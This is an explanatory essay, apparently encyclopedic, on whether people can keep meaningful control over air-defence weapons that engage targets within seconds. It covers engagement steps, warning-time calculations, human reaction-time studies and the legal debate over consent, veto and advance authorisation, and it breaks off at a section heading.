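# Whether human control is possible in machine-speed engagements

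## How an air-defence engagement works and where people can intervene

Air defence means detecting incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets, shells or drones and destroying or diverting them before they arrive. Computers began to take over parts of this work in the 1950s, and since the 1980s some systems have been able to do all of it, including firing, without a person approving each shot. Militaries accept this mainly because attacks leave so little time to respond. People disagree about whether accepting it means giving up human control.

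In the simplest case, a single anti-ship missile flies low over the water toward a warship. The ship's radar detects the missile as it comes over the horizon, and the computer fires before anyone on board has time to weigh whether to shoot. The question is whether anyone is in control.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, thinks human control is possible in machine-speed engagements. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he argues that people exercise control by deliberately deciding to start the engagement sequence. Once someone has made that decision lawfully, the weapon may complete the remaining steps alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, is much less comfortable with this.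 Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that whoever activates an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance what will trigger a shot, or exactly when or where, and treats this as a loss of human control. Both positions concern the same event, so it helps to go through it step by step.

### The engagement step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting a target to firing at it and assessing the result. In *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, Bath (2020) sorts a warship's equipment into components that detect, control and engage. A finer division of the engagement has seven steps: detect, track, identify, assign a weapon, fire, guide and assess.

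Machines do nearly all the detecting. A radar sends out energy and picks up the echo, while passive receivers pick up signals the target gives off, such as those from a missile's own radar. Software compares those signals with a stored library and displays a likely source. People influence this stage mostly through earlier choices, such as which sensors are on and which part of the sky gets the most radar time.

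The combat system then turns separate echoes into tracks. A track, in Bath's account, is everything the system knows about one object: its position and velocity, its class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), its specific type and, where possible, whether it is friend or foe. The computer must assign each new measurement to a track and then update the estimate, which can go wrong when objects fly close together or swerve. Heavy smoothing of the data gives good long-range predictions for steady targets but poor ones for manoeuvring targets, so most systems smooth the same data differently for different purposes. An operator can watch the tracks and query a label that looks wrong, but nobody can redo the calculations by hand, and nearly everything the operator knows about the missile comes from its track.

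Human judgement matters most at the identification step, when a track might be an attacking missile or an airliner. Before the track appears, the combat system already holds a set of rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine. These rules reflect what officers expect of the likely enemy and set how much evidence is enough to identify a target. The computer compares the track's identity, type and motion with the rules to reach an engagement decision. People can therefore intervene when they choose the rules and, if there is time, when they look at the particular track.

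A US naval training text, the Federation of American Scientists' *Chapter 1 Introduction*, describes the second kind of judgement in a case where the officer has time to make it. A tactical action officer, who runs the ship's weapons when the captain is absent, watches an aircraft approach for several minutes. Its radar switches from searching to following a single target, a sign that it is about to launch a missile. The officer concludes that the aircraft has hostile intent under the rules of engagement, selects a surface-to-air missile and authorises its release. If the aircraft had launched unseen and the ship had first detected the missile at the horizon, the officer would not have had those minutes. The officer would not have needed to judge intent either, since a missile heading for the ship has no innocent purpose, but would still have had to identify the object as a missile. An officer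 who gets that wrong might shoot down something else.

Assigning a weapon is mostly calculation. The computer works out which missiles, guns or jammers could stop the target, and when and where they would meet it. In the US Navy's Aegis combat system, according to Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, operators select the weapon and the computer calculates the timing and the intercept point. Ships prefer to have several layers of defence, so that a missile that survives the first meets a second. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid:

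P = [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N

Here p is the chance that one layer destroys one missile, L is the number of layers that get a shot, and N is the number of missiles. If p is 0.7 and N is five, three layers destroy the whole raid about 87 per cent of the time, two layers about 62 per cent, and one layer about 17 per cent. The formula assumes that each layer succeeds or fails independently, which is more plausible if the layers use different technologies. If an officer deliberates until it is too late for the outermost layer to fire, L falls by one, which lowers the chance of destroying the whole raid.

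To fire, the combat system gives the missile in its launcher a common clock and set of coordinates, then ignites the motor. By then, depending on the system and its setting, a person has approved this shot, had a chance to veto it, or authorised shots of this kind in advance.

A person can do little after launch. Some missiles fly on their own from the start, some receive updates on the target's position over a radio link, and others receive steering commands. In the last part of the flight, a seeker in the missile's nose usually picks up the target and the missile homes in on it.

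Then a person or a machine has to judge whether the shot worked. In the training scenario, the radar follows the aircraft down into the sea and its signals stop. The ship can save its remaining ammunition for other targets if it is confident the shot worked, but fires again if it is uncertain. A person can step in here to stop the firing or order more, provided the next layer has not already had to fire.

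Systems of very different sizes follow the same sequence. Area air and missile defence, such as Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, uses long-range missiles to protect other ships, bases or cities as well as itself. Close-in guns such as the Phalanx shoot at whatever gets past a ship's missiles. Vehicle protection systems fire at rockets and missiles that are about to hit a tank. Rocket and mortar defence protects a base or town against short-range projectiles, and counter-drone defence uses tools such as jammers, guns and other drones. Little of this depends on artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes in a set of public answers that air-defence systems generally run on simple rule-based software.

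### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers on autonomous weapons describe the engagement as a loop and ask where the person is in it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) sets out the usual meanings. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the process. Human Rights Watch used the phrase in 2012 for robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human "on the loop" oversees a process that runs automatically. "Out of the loop" (or "off the loop") means that no person takes part at all.

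These terms are useful shorthand, but they depend on where one draws the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. The missile chooses its own course to the target, so a loop drawn around that choice has no human in it. A wider loop that includes the pilot's decision to shoot at that target does have a human in it. Work gives a starker example, a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition picks its own vehicle within seconds, so a person chooses the group but not the individual vehicles. Putting a human in the loop at that last step would take 40 operators.

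The vocabulary also leaves out how much time and information the operator has. An operator is "on the loop" whether they have a minute to stop a shot or half a second, though half a second is too short to do much about a mistake. Somebody who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" has less to go on than somebody who can check the object's speed, height and radar signals, even if both have the same controls. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to the ethics of military AI, observes that a crew can also move between roles within one operation. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, suggests that it may be time to drop the loop language because it falsely implies continuous human oversight. That may go too far, since the terms do distinguish a weapon that waits for a command from one that does not, even if they don't settle whether the person could have changed the outcome.

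### The three legal duties

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who fire. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

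These duties apply to defenders too. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, any violent act against the enemy counts as an attack, even a purely defensive one, so a ship that shoots at a missile is legally carrying out an attack.

The duties also fall on people, and the ICRC and Work agree that a machine cannot take over a legal judgement. If a weapon will pick its targets without further human input, somebody has to make that judgement before switching it on. In the ICRC's view, which it acknowledges is not the only one, the attack begins when the weapon is switched on, and the commander must be satisfied that every shot it could take, anywhere in the area and for as long as it stays active, would be lawful. That is feasible only under strict limits on targets, place and time. The standard is easy to meet for the lone missile over open water, because missiles are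 military objects by nature and there may be no civilians for miles. It is much harder to meet when a ship leaves the same system running beside a busy air route.

Both sides allow human judgement to come before the engagement, but they disagree about what must follow that judgement. The ICRC wants a treaty to require effective human supervision of autonomous weapons and the ability to intervene in time. Work considers such a blanket rule neither realistic nor desirable, and he reads the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons as not requiring a human either in or on the loop. For a ship with seconds to respond, much of the disagreement depends on whether a human can intervene in time.

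### From SAGE to the systems of the 1980s

Human judgement moved to the front of the sequence gradually. Research traces the first push toward automated air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, in which Japanese pilots flew their aircraft into American ships. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 prompted the second. The US Air Force turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose new Lincoln Laboratory designed the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network to defend North America against bombers.

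According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, SAGE radars sent their reports over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer combined them into tracks, assigned interceptor aircraft and steered them toward the bombers. The first of these computers went into operation on 1 July 1958, and in 1963 the full network had 24 direction centres, each with more than 100 operator stations. Operators gave aircraft identification numbers by holding a pointing device called a light gun against the screen, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. They also gave the orders to engage. Later the system could pass updates to the weapons without a person in between. By 1963, however, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, and a missile gives much less warning.

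The Navy wanted something similar that would fit on a ship. In 1955 Commander Irvin McNally, a radar specialist, set out the idea for the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) in 15 typed pages, according to *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System* by David Boslaugh, a retired captain who worked on the project. McNally had the mass Japanese air attacks in mind and asked for a system that could follow 1,000 tracks at once, which the Navy later cut to 250. The computer would rank the threats and recommend a weapon for each, but Boslaugh writes that its designers did not mean it to replace human judgement and that it "would not pull the firing key". The Navy tested NTDS at sea in October 1961 on an aircraft carrier and two frigates, according to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*.

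In the first ships with the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), crews passed targets from the new computers to a separate set of consoles, where someone fired the missiles. In 1960 the project's officers proposed merging the two, which would save equipment, two crew members, and seconds in handing over a dangerous target. Boslaugh recounts in *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* that many in the bureau responsible for naval weapons resented the proposal. Some demanded that Joseph Randolph, the officer in charge of the change, promise in writing to resign his commission if he failed, and he did. The frigate Wainwright, due for commissioning around January 1966, was the first ship to get the new arrangement. A person still fired the missiles, but now from a panel on the computer system that had ranked the targets.

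The next generation of systems could operate without that person for a time. Aegis first deployed in 1983 aboard the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, and the US Army introduced Patriot in the same decade. Both have automatic modes for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. Both can return quickly to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

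## How many seconds a person has

Whether a person can intervene in time depends partly on the time budget, which is the number of seconds left for a human decision. It equals the warning time minus the time the computer takes to form and classify a track and the time the interceptor takes to fly out. The warning time runs from the first detection to the latest moment at which an interceptor can usefully meet the threat. If no time is left, the person has to decide before the attack begins.

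### The radar horizon and the time budget

For a ship facing a low-flying missile, the curve of the Earth limits the warning time. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile close to the water stays out of sight until it clears the horizon. Engineers estimate the distance at which that happens with a short formula:

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The constant allows for the atmosphere, which normally bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little past the geometric horizon.

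A missile flying 5 metres above the sea comes into view of a ship's radar on a 20-metre mast when it is about 27.6 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound, it takes 28 seconds.

The officer in charge gets only part of that. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 5 km out, the computer needs 6 seconds to form and classify the track, and the interceptor averages 800 metres per second. The budget B is then:

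B = (d − r)/v − t − r/u

In this formula, r is the distance at which the interceptor must meet the missile, v is the missile's speed, t is the time the computer takes and u is the interceptor's speed. A person has about 63 seconds against the slower missile and about 10 against the faster one. The faster missile has a little over three times the speed but leaves only about a sixth of the time, because the computer and the interceptor take the same 12 seconds in both cases.

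These are round numbers, and real ships will differ. Even if nobody pauses, the ship can't intercept the faster missile more than about 9.6 km away. Each second spent deciding brings the intercept point roughly 440 metres closer. An officer who wants the first intercept at 15 km, to leave room for a second shot, has 17 seconds to decide when facing the slower missile and none when facing the faster one.

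The computer can also take a larger share of the available time. In an example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, the system reaction time is 10 seconds. A missile detected 56 km away and flying at the speed of sound comes 3.4 km closer before the ship can launch anything. At three times that speed, it would come more than 10 km closer.

### Timelines by type of threat

The table below compares the total time to impact for several threats, before subtracting the time that computers and interceptors need. The speeds and distances are illustrative. The times for ballistic missiles and mortar shells are calculated as √(2R/g), the flight time of an object launched at 45 degrees with no air resistance, where R is the range and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

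| Threat | Assumed case | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-range ballistic missile | 1,000 km range, seen from launch | 7.5 minutes |
| Short-range ballistic missile | 300 km range, seen from launch | 4 minutes |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s, seen at 27.6 km | 92 seconds |
| Small drone | 30 m/s, seen at 1 km | 33 seconds |
| Mortar shell | 5 km range, seen from launch | 32 seconds |
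| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 1,000 m/s, seen at 27.6 km | 28 seconds |
| Hypersonic sea-skimming missile | 2,700 m/s, seen at 27.6 km | 10 seconds |
| Anti-tank rocket | 300 m/s, fired from 150 m | 0.5 seconds |

Published figures broadly agree with these. In a statement quoted in Isegoria's blog post *They both fly low and move fast*, the US Navy says its destroyers and cruisers have "on the order of several minutes" to detect, track and launch against a hypersonic warhead on a ballistic path. It says a low-flying missile can hit as little as 10 seconds after crossing the radar horizon. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy article on human control of weapons, says that vehicle protection systems operate in milliseconds and that rocket and mortar defences intercept within seconds of radar detection.

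A defender has minutes to respond to a ballistic missile, but often has to wait because an interceptor can reach the warhead only near the end of the warhead's flight. An officer can use that wait to check the track without reducing the distance at which the warhead is intercepted.

Small drones fly much more slowly than supersonic missiles but can leave a defender no more time to respond. A drone flying at 30 metres per second is slower than many cars on a motorway. If the defender first notices it a kilometre away, it arrives in about half a minute.

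### Why gliders shorten the warning

Hypersonic weapons and the warheads of longer-range ballistic missiles both fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but a hypersonic glider follows a different path. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race*, a ballistic missile's rockets burn out within a few minutes of launch, and the warhead then follows a predictable arc high into space and back. A boost-glide weapon starts out the same way, but its glider spends most of the flight in the upper atmosphere. Satellite Observation's *Detecting hypersonics* (2018) puts the glider's altitude at about 30 to 100 km and notes that the glider can go at least as far as a ballistic warhead on the same booster.

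By the horizon formula, a warhead 300 km up comes into a ground radar's view about 2,300 km away, and a glider at 30 km comes into view about 730 km away. If both cover 4 km of ground every second, the radar could give nine and a half minutes' warning of the warhead and three minutes' warning of the glider. The warhead would have to fly three times as fast to cut its warning time to three minutes. These warning times are upper limits, since a real radar may lack the power to see that far.

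Air University (2026), the US Air Force's education centre, puts more weight on speed. It argues that gliders pass from one radar's field of view to the next so quickly that radars on land, ships and aircraft can hardly track them continuously. The difficulty is real, but it is largely due to the gliders' low altitude. A radar can keep an equally fast ballistic warhead in view for much longer because the warhead flies higher.

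Manoeuvring leaves the defender even less time. Once a radar has tracked part of a ballistic arc, a computer can estimate where the warhead will land. A glider can turn, so the defender may not know until late in the flight which city or base it threatens or where to send an interceptor. Some ballistic warheads can also swerve, using technology that dates from the 1960s, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says they do so after re-entering the atmosphere, in roughly the last few minutes of flight.

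The US National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) supports the general point that a defender can lose as much time by seeing a missile late as by facing a faster one, although the study is not about gliders. The study committee had heard that a missile at Mach 8 (eight times the speed of sound) would be much harder to shoot down than one at Mach 6.5. In its simple model of the time to detection and interception, a moderate reduction in the slower missile's radar cross-section, which determines how strongly it reflects radar, could cancel the difference.

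Cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft, involve a similar trade-off. Flying high saves fuel and extends their range but makes detection more likely, according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). Flying low keeps them below the defender's line of sight, and over land, hills can also hide them.

### How long people take to decide

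Noticing a change on a screen and pressing a button takes about a second. *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks* (Fox, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Air Force laboratory experiment in which 29 volunteers followed red circles on a display that imitated some of the demands of Aegis. They pressed a button whenever the circles entered or left a quarter of the screen. They averaged 0.8 seconds and got 92 per cent right with two circles, and averaged 1.0 seconds and got 79 per cent right with six. Hundreds of friendly symbols on the screen slowed the average response from 0.7 to 1.1 seconds.

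Response times varied widely around those averages, and some were several seconds long. The task was much easier than a real engagement, because the red circles were hostile by definition and nobody had to decide whether to shoot. Fox and colleagues say there is little research on how people perform in realistic threat detection.

Hurault, Froger and colleagues (2025), in *Optimisation cognitive de la prise de décision dans les systèmes fortement automatisés*, tested a task closer to a firing decision, although the scenarios were attacks on ground targets. Seventy French fighter aircrew each read a five-second briefing and then watched a ten-second cockpit video of a dive toward a target. They had to shoot only if four details matched the briefing: the type of target, a landmark, their relative positions, and the direction of attack. Experts, who averaged about 1,180 hours in fighters, answered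 in 6.6 seconds and got 73 per cent right. Crew members with about 100 hours took 7.1 seconds and got 55 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The less experienced group then trained for 45 minutes with feedback after every video. Their average time fell to 6.4 seconds and their accuracy rose to 61.5 per cent, which meant they still got more than a third of the decisions wrong. Everyone had to answer within the ten-second clip, so the test didn't measure how much better they would have done with a minute.

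Hurault and colleagues also collected 40 accounts of real operations from 16 experienced aircrew. A decision about shooting came up in 34 of them, and in 28 of those the crew held fire. The sample is small, and the crews were attacking rather than defending, but it suggests that human judgement is worth leaving time for, partly because these crews often used it to decide against a shot.

Neither experiment required anyone to work out an unfamiliar situation from scratch. Doing so produces what psychologists call situation awareness. ARI describes three levels of it, each dependent on the one before: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An officer who has noticed a track but doesn't know whether it is following an airline route has reached only the first level.

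Most of the evidence on how long a person needs to take control comes from drivers. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a video while the car drives itself, but must take over when the car reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than the mean, so allowing only the mean time would give them too little.

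A driver who has started to steer may still not understand the situation. Recommendations based on the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare are to give drivers 5 to 15 seconds in total, about 6 seconds more than the takeover itself takes. Shorter warnings tend to produce quick but poor reactions, such as overcorrecting. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises experiments with similar results, in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice and most safely with 7, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30.

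*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) gives similar figures. People need roughly 7 to 20 seconds to rebuild a mental picture of the layout of the traffic around them, and 20 seconds or more to judge the speed of other vehicles relative to their own.

ARI, which uses driver research to support a proposed five-second minimum before some lethal engagements, gives shorter times. It puts the lower limit for even minimal awareness at about 3 seconds, with diminishing gains after about 7. Seven seconds may well be enough to steer safely around an obstacle, but an identification decision depends on understanding, which the longer figures suggest keeps improving for some time after that.

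### From drivers to weapon crews

Weapon crews have some advantages over drivers, because they have trained for the task and are probably watching their screens in a dangerous area. Liang and colleagues also discuss records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, in which the average time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the research literature. They take the gap as a sign that real cars and simulators can give quite different results, so even the figures for driving are uncertain.

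Other differences make the crew's task harder. A driver looks up and sees the road, while an officer sees symbols and has to infer what they stand for. Mutzenich and colleagues discuss a closer match, the remote operators who supervise or steer driverless vehicles from elsewhere and also depend on what the sensors send them. Braking is also fairly safe for a driver who is unsure, but an officer has no equivalent, since firing may destroy an airliner and waiting may lose the ship. An enemy may be trying to confuse the officer, who may also have to consult someone else before acting.

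The driver studies are most useful as a warning against giving people only a few seconds when they have been doing something else. If drivers need 7 to 20 seconds to rebuild their picture of ordinary traffic, an officer who has just turned to the screen probably can't understand a crowded air picture in five. An officer who has followed the same picture for an hour and only has to fit one new track into it might need far less time, but the driver studies don't measure this.

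Given those limits, the 63 seconds in the worked case look like enough for a real decision about a single missile. An officer could check the track's speed, height and signals, and perhaps ask a colleague. Ten seconds would allow a quick comparison of a few known cues, something like the French test, in which even the experts were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Against a missile at 2,700 metres per second, the formula gives about minus four seconds, which means the ship could not intercept it 5 km out even if it fired as soon as the computer had a track. An anti-tank rocket fired from 150 metres arrives before most people would have pressed a button.

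### What adds seconds and what removes them

The most direct way to get more time is to put the radar higher. Raising the mast from 20 to 30 metres would add about 4 km to the horizon, or 4 seconds against the faster missile. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of about 400 km against the same target. If the radar is powerful enough to detect the missile at that distance, it could give more than six minutes' warning of the faster missile and 22 minutes' of the slower one.

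Satellites extend this further, which matters most for weapons that stay out of the ship's sight for nearly their whole flight. DIACC's *Hypersonic Aircraft* gives an example of a hypersonic missile that flies for just over six minutes. If the missile came in low, a ship that relied on the sensors on its own mast might see only the last ten seconds or so of such a flight. Air University says developers of defences against gliders increasingly rely on satellites in low and medium Earth orbits, which are closer to the target than traditional early-warning satellites.

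A ship 20 km ahead of the defending ship, directly under the missile's path and with the same radar, would detect a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second 20 seconds earlier, and one flying at 300 metres per second 67 seconds earlier. To use all of that time, the defending ship must receive the track quickly and be able to guide its interceptor beyond its own horizon. If it can't, the crew still learns from the early report that a missile is coming and from which direction, and can do some of their thinking before it appears on their own radar.

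Atmospheric conditions change how far away radar can detect a missile, and therefore how much time a person has. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* cites data from 20 US Navy live-fire exercises in which the range at which an Aegis radar gained a firm track varied with conditions by as much as a factor of three or four. Layers of air at different temperatures and humidities can trap radar waves and carry them far beyond the normal horizon, an effect called ducting. They can also leave gaps in which the radar detects nothing. If bad conditions halved the detection range in the worked case, the time available against the slower missile would fall from 63 seconds to 17, and there would be no time against the faster one.

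A crew that knows about such conditions can allow for them. Filipoff describes a prototype system that measured the atmosphere around a ship with small instrument-carrying rockets and modelled it. Navy units had tested the system on deployment by 2001, but he finds almost no sign of such tools in the operational fleet. After missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea in 2016, the Navy's centre for surface warfare said that perhaps the most significant lesson was how the local environment affected combat systems. Its earlier knowledge of this effect had come from computer simulations and from exercises in easier conditions off Virginia and southern California.

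Near coasts, clutter (radar energy reflected from land, waves and rain) can also hide a small or low target. In an older article from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne warned that sea-skimming missiles near land could overburden many of the ship sensors then in use. He called for better radars, and for more automation to shorten the reaction time.

Machine learning now helps separate real threats from sea clutter on radar. Taylor (2025), in *Beyond the horizon*, reports that algorithms can do this in seconds rather than minutes, and Watermolen considers such filtering especially useful against small drones. If it works as described, it could give operators much more time to examine what the radar has found.

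Automatic classification can also use up the time it is supposed to save. Mutzenich and colleagues describe the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software took 6 seconds to recognise her and did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before the collision. If an air-defence computer is similarly slow to classify an object as a missile or an aircraft, its operator could receive the warning too late to check it.

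Faster software doesn't necessarily give people more time, either, because a commander can use the saved seconds for something else. Suppose the computer in the worked case needs 2 seconds instead of 6 to form and classify the track. The officer could then have 14 seconds rather than 10 to consider the faster missile. Or the officer could still have 10 seconds, and the ship could intercept the missile nearly 2 km further out, with a better chance of firing again if the first shot fails.

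## Affirmative consent, veto and advance authorisation

When little time is available, somebody has to decide in advance what the weapon does if the officer runs out of time. The table below defines three forms of human control by what happens if nobody acts, what the person knows, and when they make the judgement.

| Form of control | If nobody acts once the track appears | What the person knows when deciding | When the person decides |
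|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative consent | The weapon holds fire | This particular track, as the display shows it | After the machine recommends a shot |
| Veto | The weapon fires | This particular track, and that the machine is about to fire | During the veto window |
| Advance authorisation | The weapon fires if the track meets the conditions | What kinds of object are likely to appear | Before the track appears, perhaps by days |

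Consent and veto give the same result if the officer always decides in time, because an officer who wants the shot approves it under consent and doesn't block it under veto. The results differ only when the officer is late, distracted or undecided. Advance authorisation gives the officer much more time to think, but the decision is about a class of objects rather than the specific object that later appears.

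Crews can also combine these forms. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, an Aegis crew sets the system's limits before using its automatic mode, then watches it and steps in if it seems to malfunction.

Engineers described similar arrangements long before the debate about autonomous weapons. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale of automation starts with a person doing everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves, which is affirmative consent. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the person afterwards.

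Advance authorisation fits this scale poorly because, at the moment of firing, it looks like level 7 or above whether an officer spent a week working on the limits or switched the system on without reading them. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers can aim for high levels of both. He is writing about computer applications in general, so whether weapons crews can achieve both in a fast engagement remains an open question.

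### Choosing the default

A simple model helps to compare the defaults when a person cannot act in time. Let p be the chance that the track is hostile, M the harm if an attacker gets through, and W the harm of a wrongful shot:

Expected harm of holding fire = p × M

Expected harm of firing = (1 − p) × W

Firing is the better default when W/M is less than p/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, that means firing is better unless a wrongful shot is more than nine times as bad as a missed attacker. At p = 0.01, holding fire is better unless a missed attacker is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful shot. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 30 sailors on average, and a wrongful shot would kill 150 airline passengers. Counting only deaths, firing is the better default if p is above about 0.83.

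The value of p depends heavily on where the ship is. Suppose the computer's criteria pick out 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a battle where half of all tracks are hostile, a track that meets the criteria is hostile about 99 per cent of the time. Beside a busy air route where one track in a thousand is hostile, the figure is about 9 per cent with the same computer and criteria. A commander therefore has good reason to choose the default for the place and the day rather than leave it at a factory setting.

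The model assumes that interceptors never miss and that nothing else can stop the attacker. If a later layer of defence would stop 70 per cent of attackers, holding fire would do less expected harm. At p = 0.9, it would be the better default if a wrongful shot were more than 2.7 times as bad as a missed attacker, instead of more than nine times.

The model also covers only one track at a time, so it leaves out correlated machine errors. Suppose 20 ships use the same software, and each computer has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless track for a hostile one. On average, one ship fires wrongly. There is almost no chance that ten ships do so if the errors are independent, but if they all come from the same fault, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 do, possibly before any crew can warn the others. Officers with the same training can also make the same mistake, but they are less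 likely to make it in the same second.

The model also leaves out responsibility. It counts a death as equally bad whether the enemy's missile or the ship's own missile causes it, and many people would disagree. One could raise W to reflect that, but W would then combine a moral judgement with an estimate of harm. Nor does the model provide a way to decide whether the officer who failed to press a button or the commander who chose the default should answer for a wrongful shot.

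Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) that letting an attack go ahead unless a person intervenes undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. This objection would still apply even if a calculation of expected harm favoured firing by default.

### When a veto is too short to be control

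Some critics go further and say that a veto is not control at all if its window is too short. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person controls a shot only if they can stop it when it is wrong and allow it when it is right.
2. To do that, they must understand the situation well enough to tell a wrong shot from a right one.
3. Reaching that understanding takes time.
4. In some engagements, the veto window is shorter than the time needed.
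5. In those engagements, whether the person stops the shot does not depend on whether the shot is wrong.
6. The veto therefore gives the person no control over that shot.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, supervising an autonomous system requires situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so. A stop button provides only the last of these. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz draws on Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned that people may realise too late that they should turn off a machine that works faster than they do. Wiener added that even if they can still change its course, they may lack the information to decide whether they should.

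According to Sharkey, deliberate reasoning is slow and easily disrupted by stress, so a hurried operator falls back on fast, automatic reasoning. This suppresses doubt and favours whatever the computer has suggested. It also fills gaps with a plausible story, so an operator who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may conclude they are loading rifles.

The argument is strongest for windows of a second or two. With longer windows, the person's choice may depend partly on whether the shot is wrong. The French fighter crews who had ten seconds to compare a target with a briefing were right 73 per cent of the time, well above chance. Suppose an officer judges both right and wrong shots with 73 per cent accuracy, and ten of every 100 shots the machine would take are wrong. The officer would stop about seven of the wrong shots, but also about 24 of the right ones. This veto gives the officer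 some influence, but it reduces total harm only if a wrongful shot is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a missed attacker.

An officer who has been following the airspace may have done much of the necessary thinking before the veto window opens, so the length of the window should be compared with the time the officer still needs to decide.

The same argument counts against consent. An officer with three seconds to approve a shot knows no more than an officer with three seconds to stop it, although an officer who freezes prevents the shot under consent and allows it under veto. Sharkey rejects both arrangements. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Sharkey wants a commander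 to deliberate about each target with full awareness of the area, and to be able to call off the attack quickly.

No crew could do that in ten seconds. Some of Sharkey's examples involve people on the ground, such as a man who looks like a combatant but is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. He also applies the argument to air defence. Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003, and he blames these errors on the demand for a fast veto. His conditions make sense where the target could be a civilian or a friendly aircraft, but are probably too strict for a missile approaching a ship over empty water.

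A common reply is that humans may exercise control earlier, when they decide to activate the system. The Cove accepts that approval is too slow in time-critical fights and that a veto often comes too late. It proposes the term "human-starts-the-loop", because people choose the settings and the machine does nothing until someone activates it. Aegis crews know they may not be able to interrupt a shot, so they work hard on the settings beforehand. The Cove limits this argument to fights where speed is essential and says a human must approve each shot in operations such as today's drone strikes, where operators have minutes or hours.

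Anyone who makes this reply concedes that the short veto does not give people control. Whether the earlier decision gives them control depends on how well the person who made it understood what the system would do. Schwarz doubts that people can understand machine-learning systems this well. Her example is a neural network that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from dogs but was actually detecting snow in the background. Her doubt applies less to older air-defence systems, whose rules an officer can read.

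Another reply is that a final human click would not solve the problem, because a hurried click may be only a formality. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, imagines a naval officer whose computer identifies a boat as hostile with 94 per cent confidence. She has time to read the figure but not to ask what could explain the other 6 per cent, and she approves the strike. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, July 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, describe a similar operator. He or she has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire, and must confirm the machine's work without time to check it. ARI would give such operators more time, while Wesley and Poynton would often have a commander make the judgement earlier.

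### The five-second minimum

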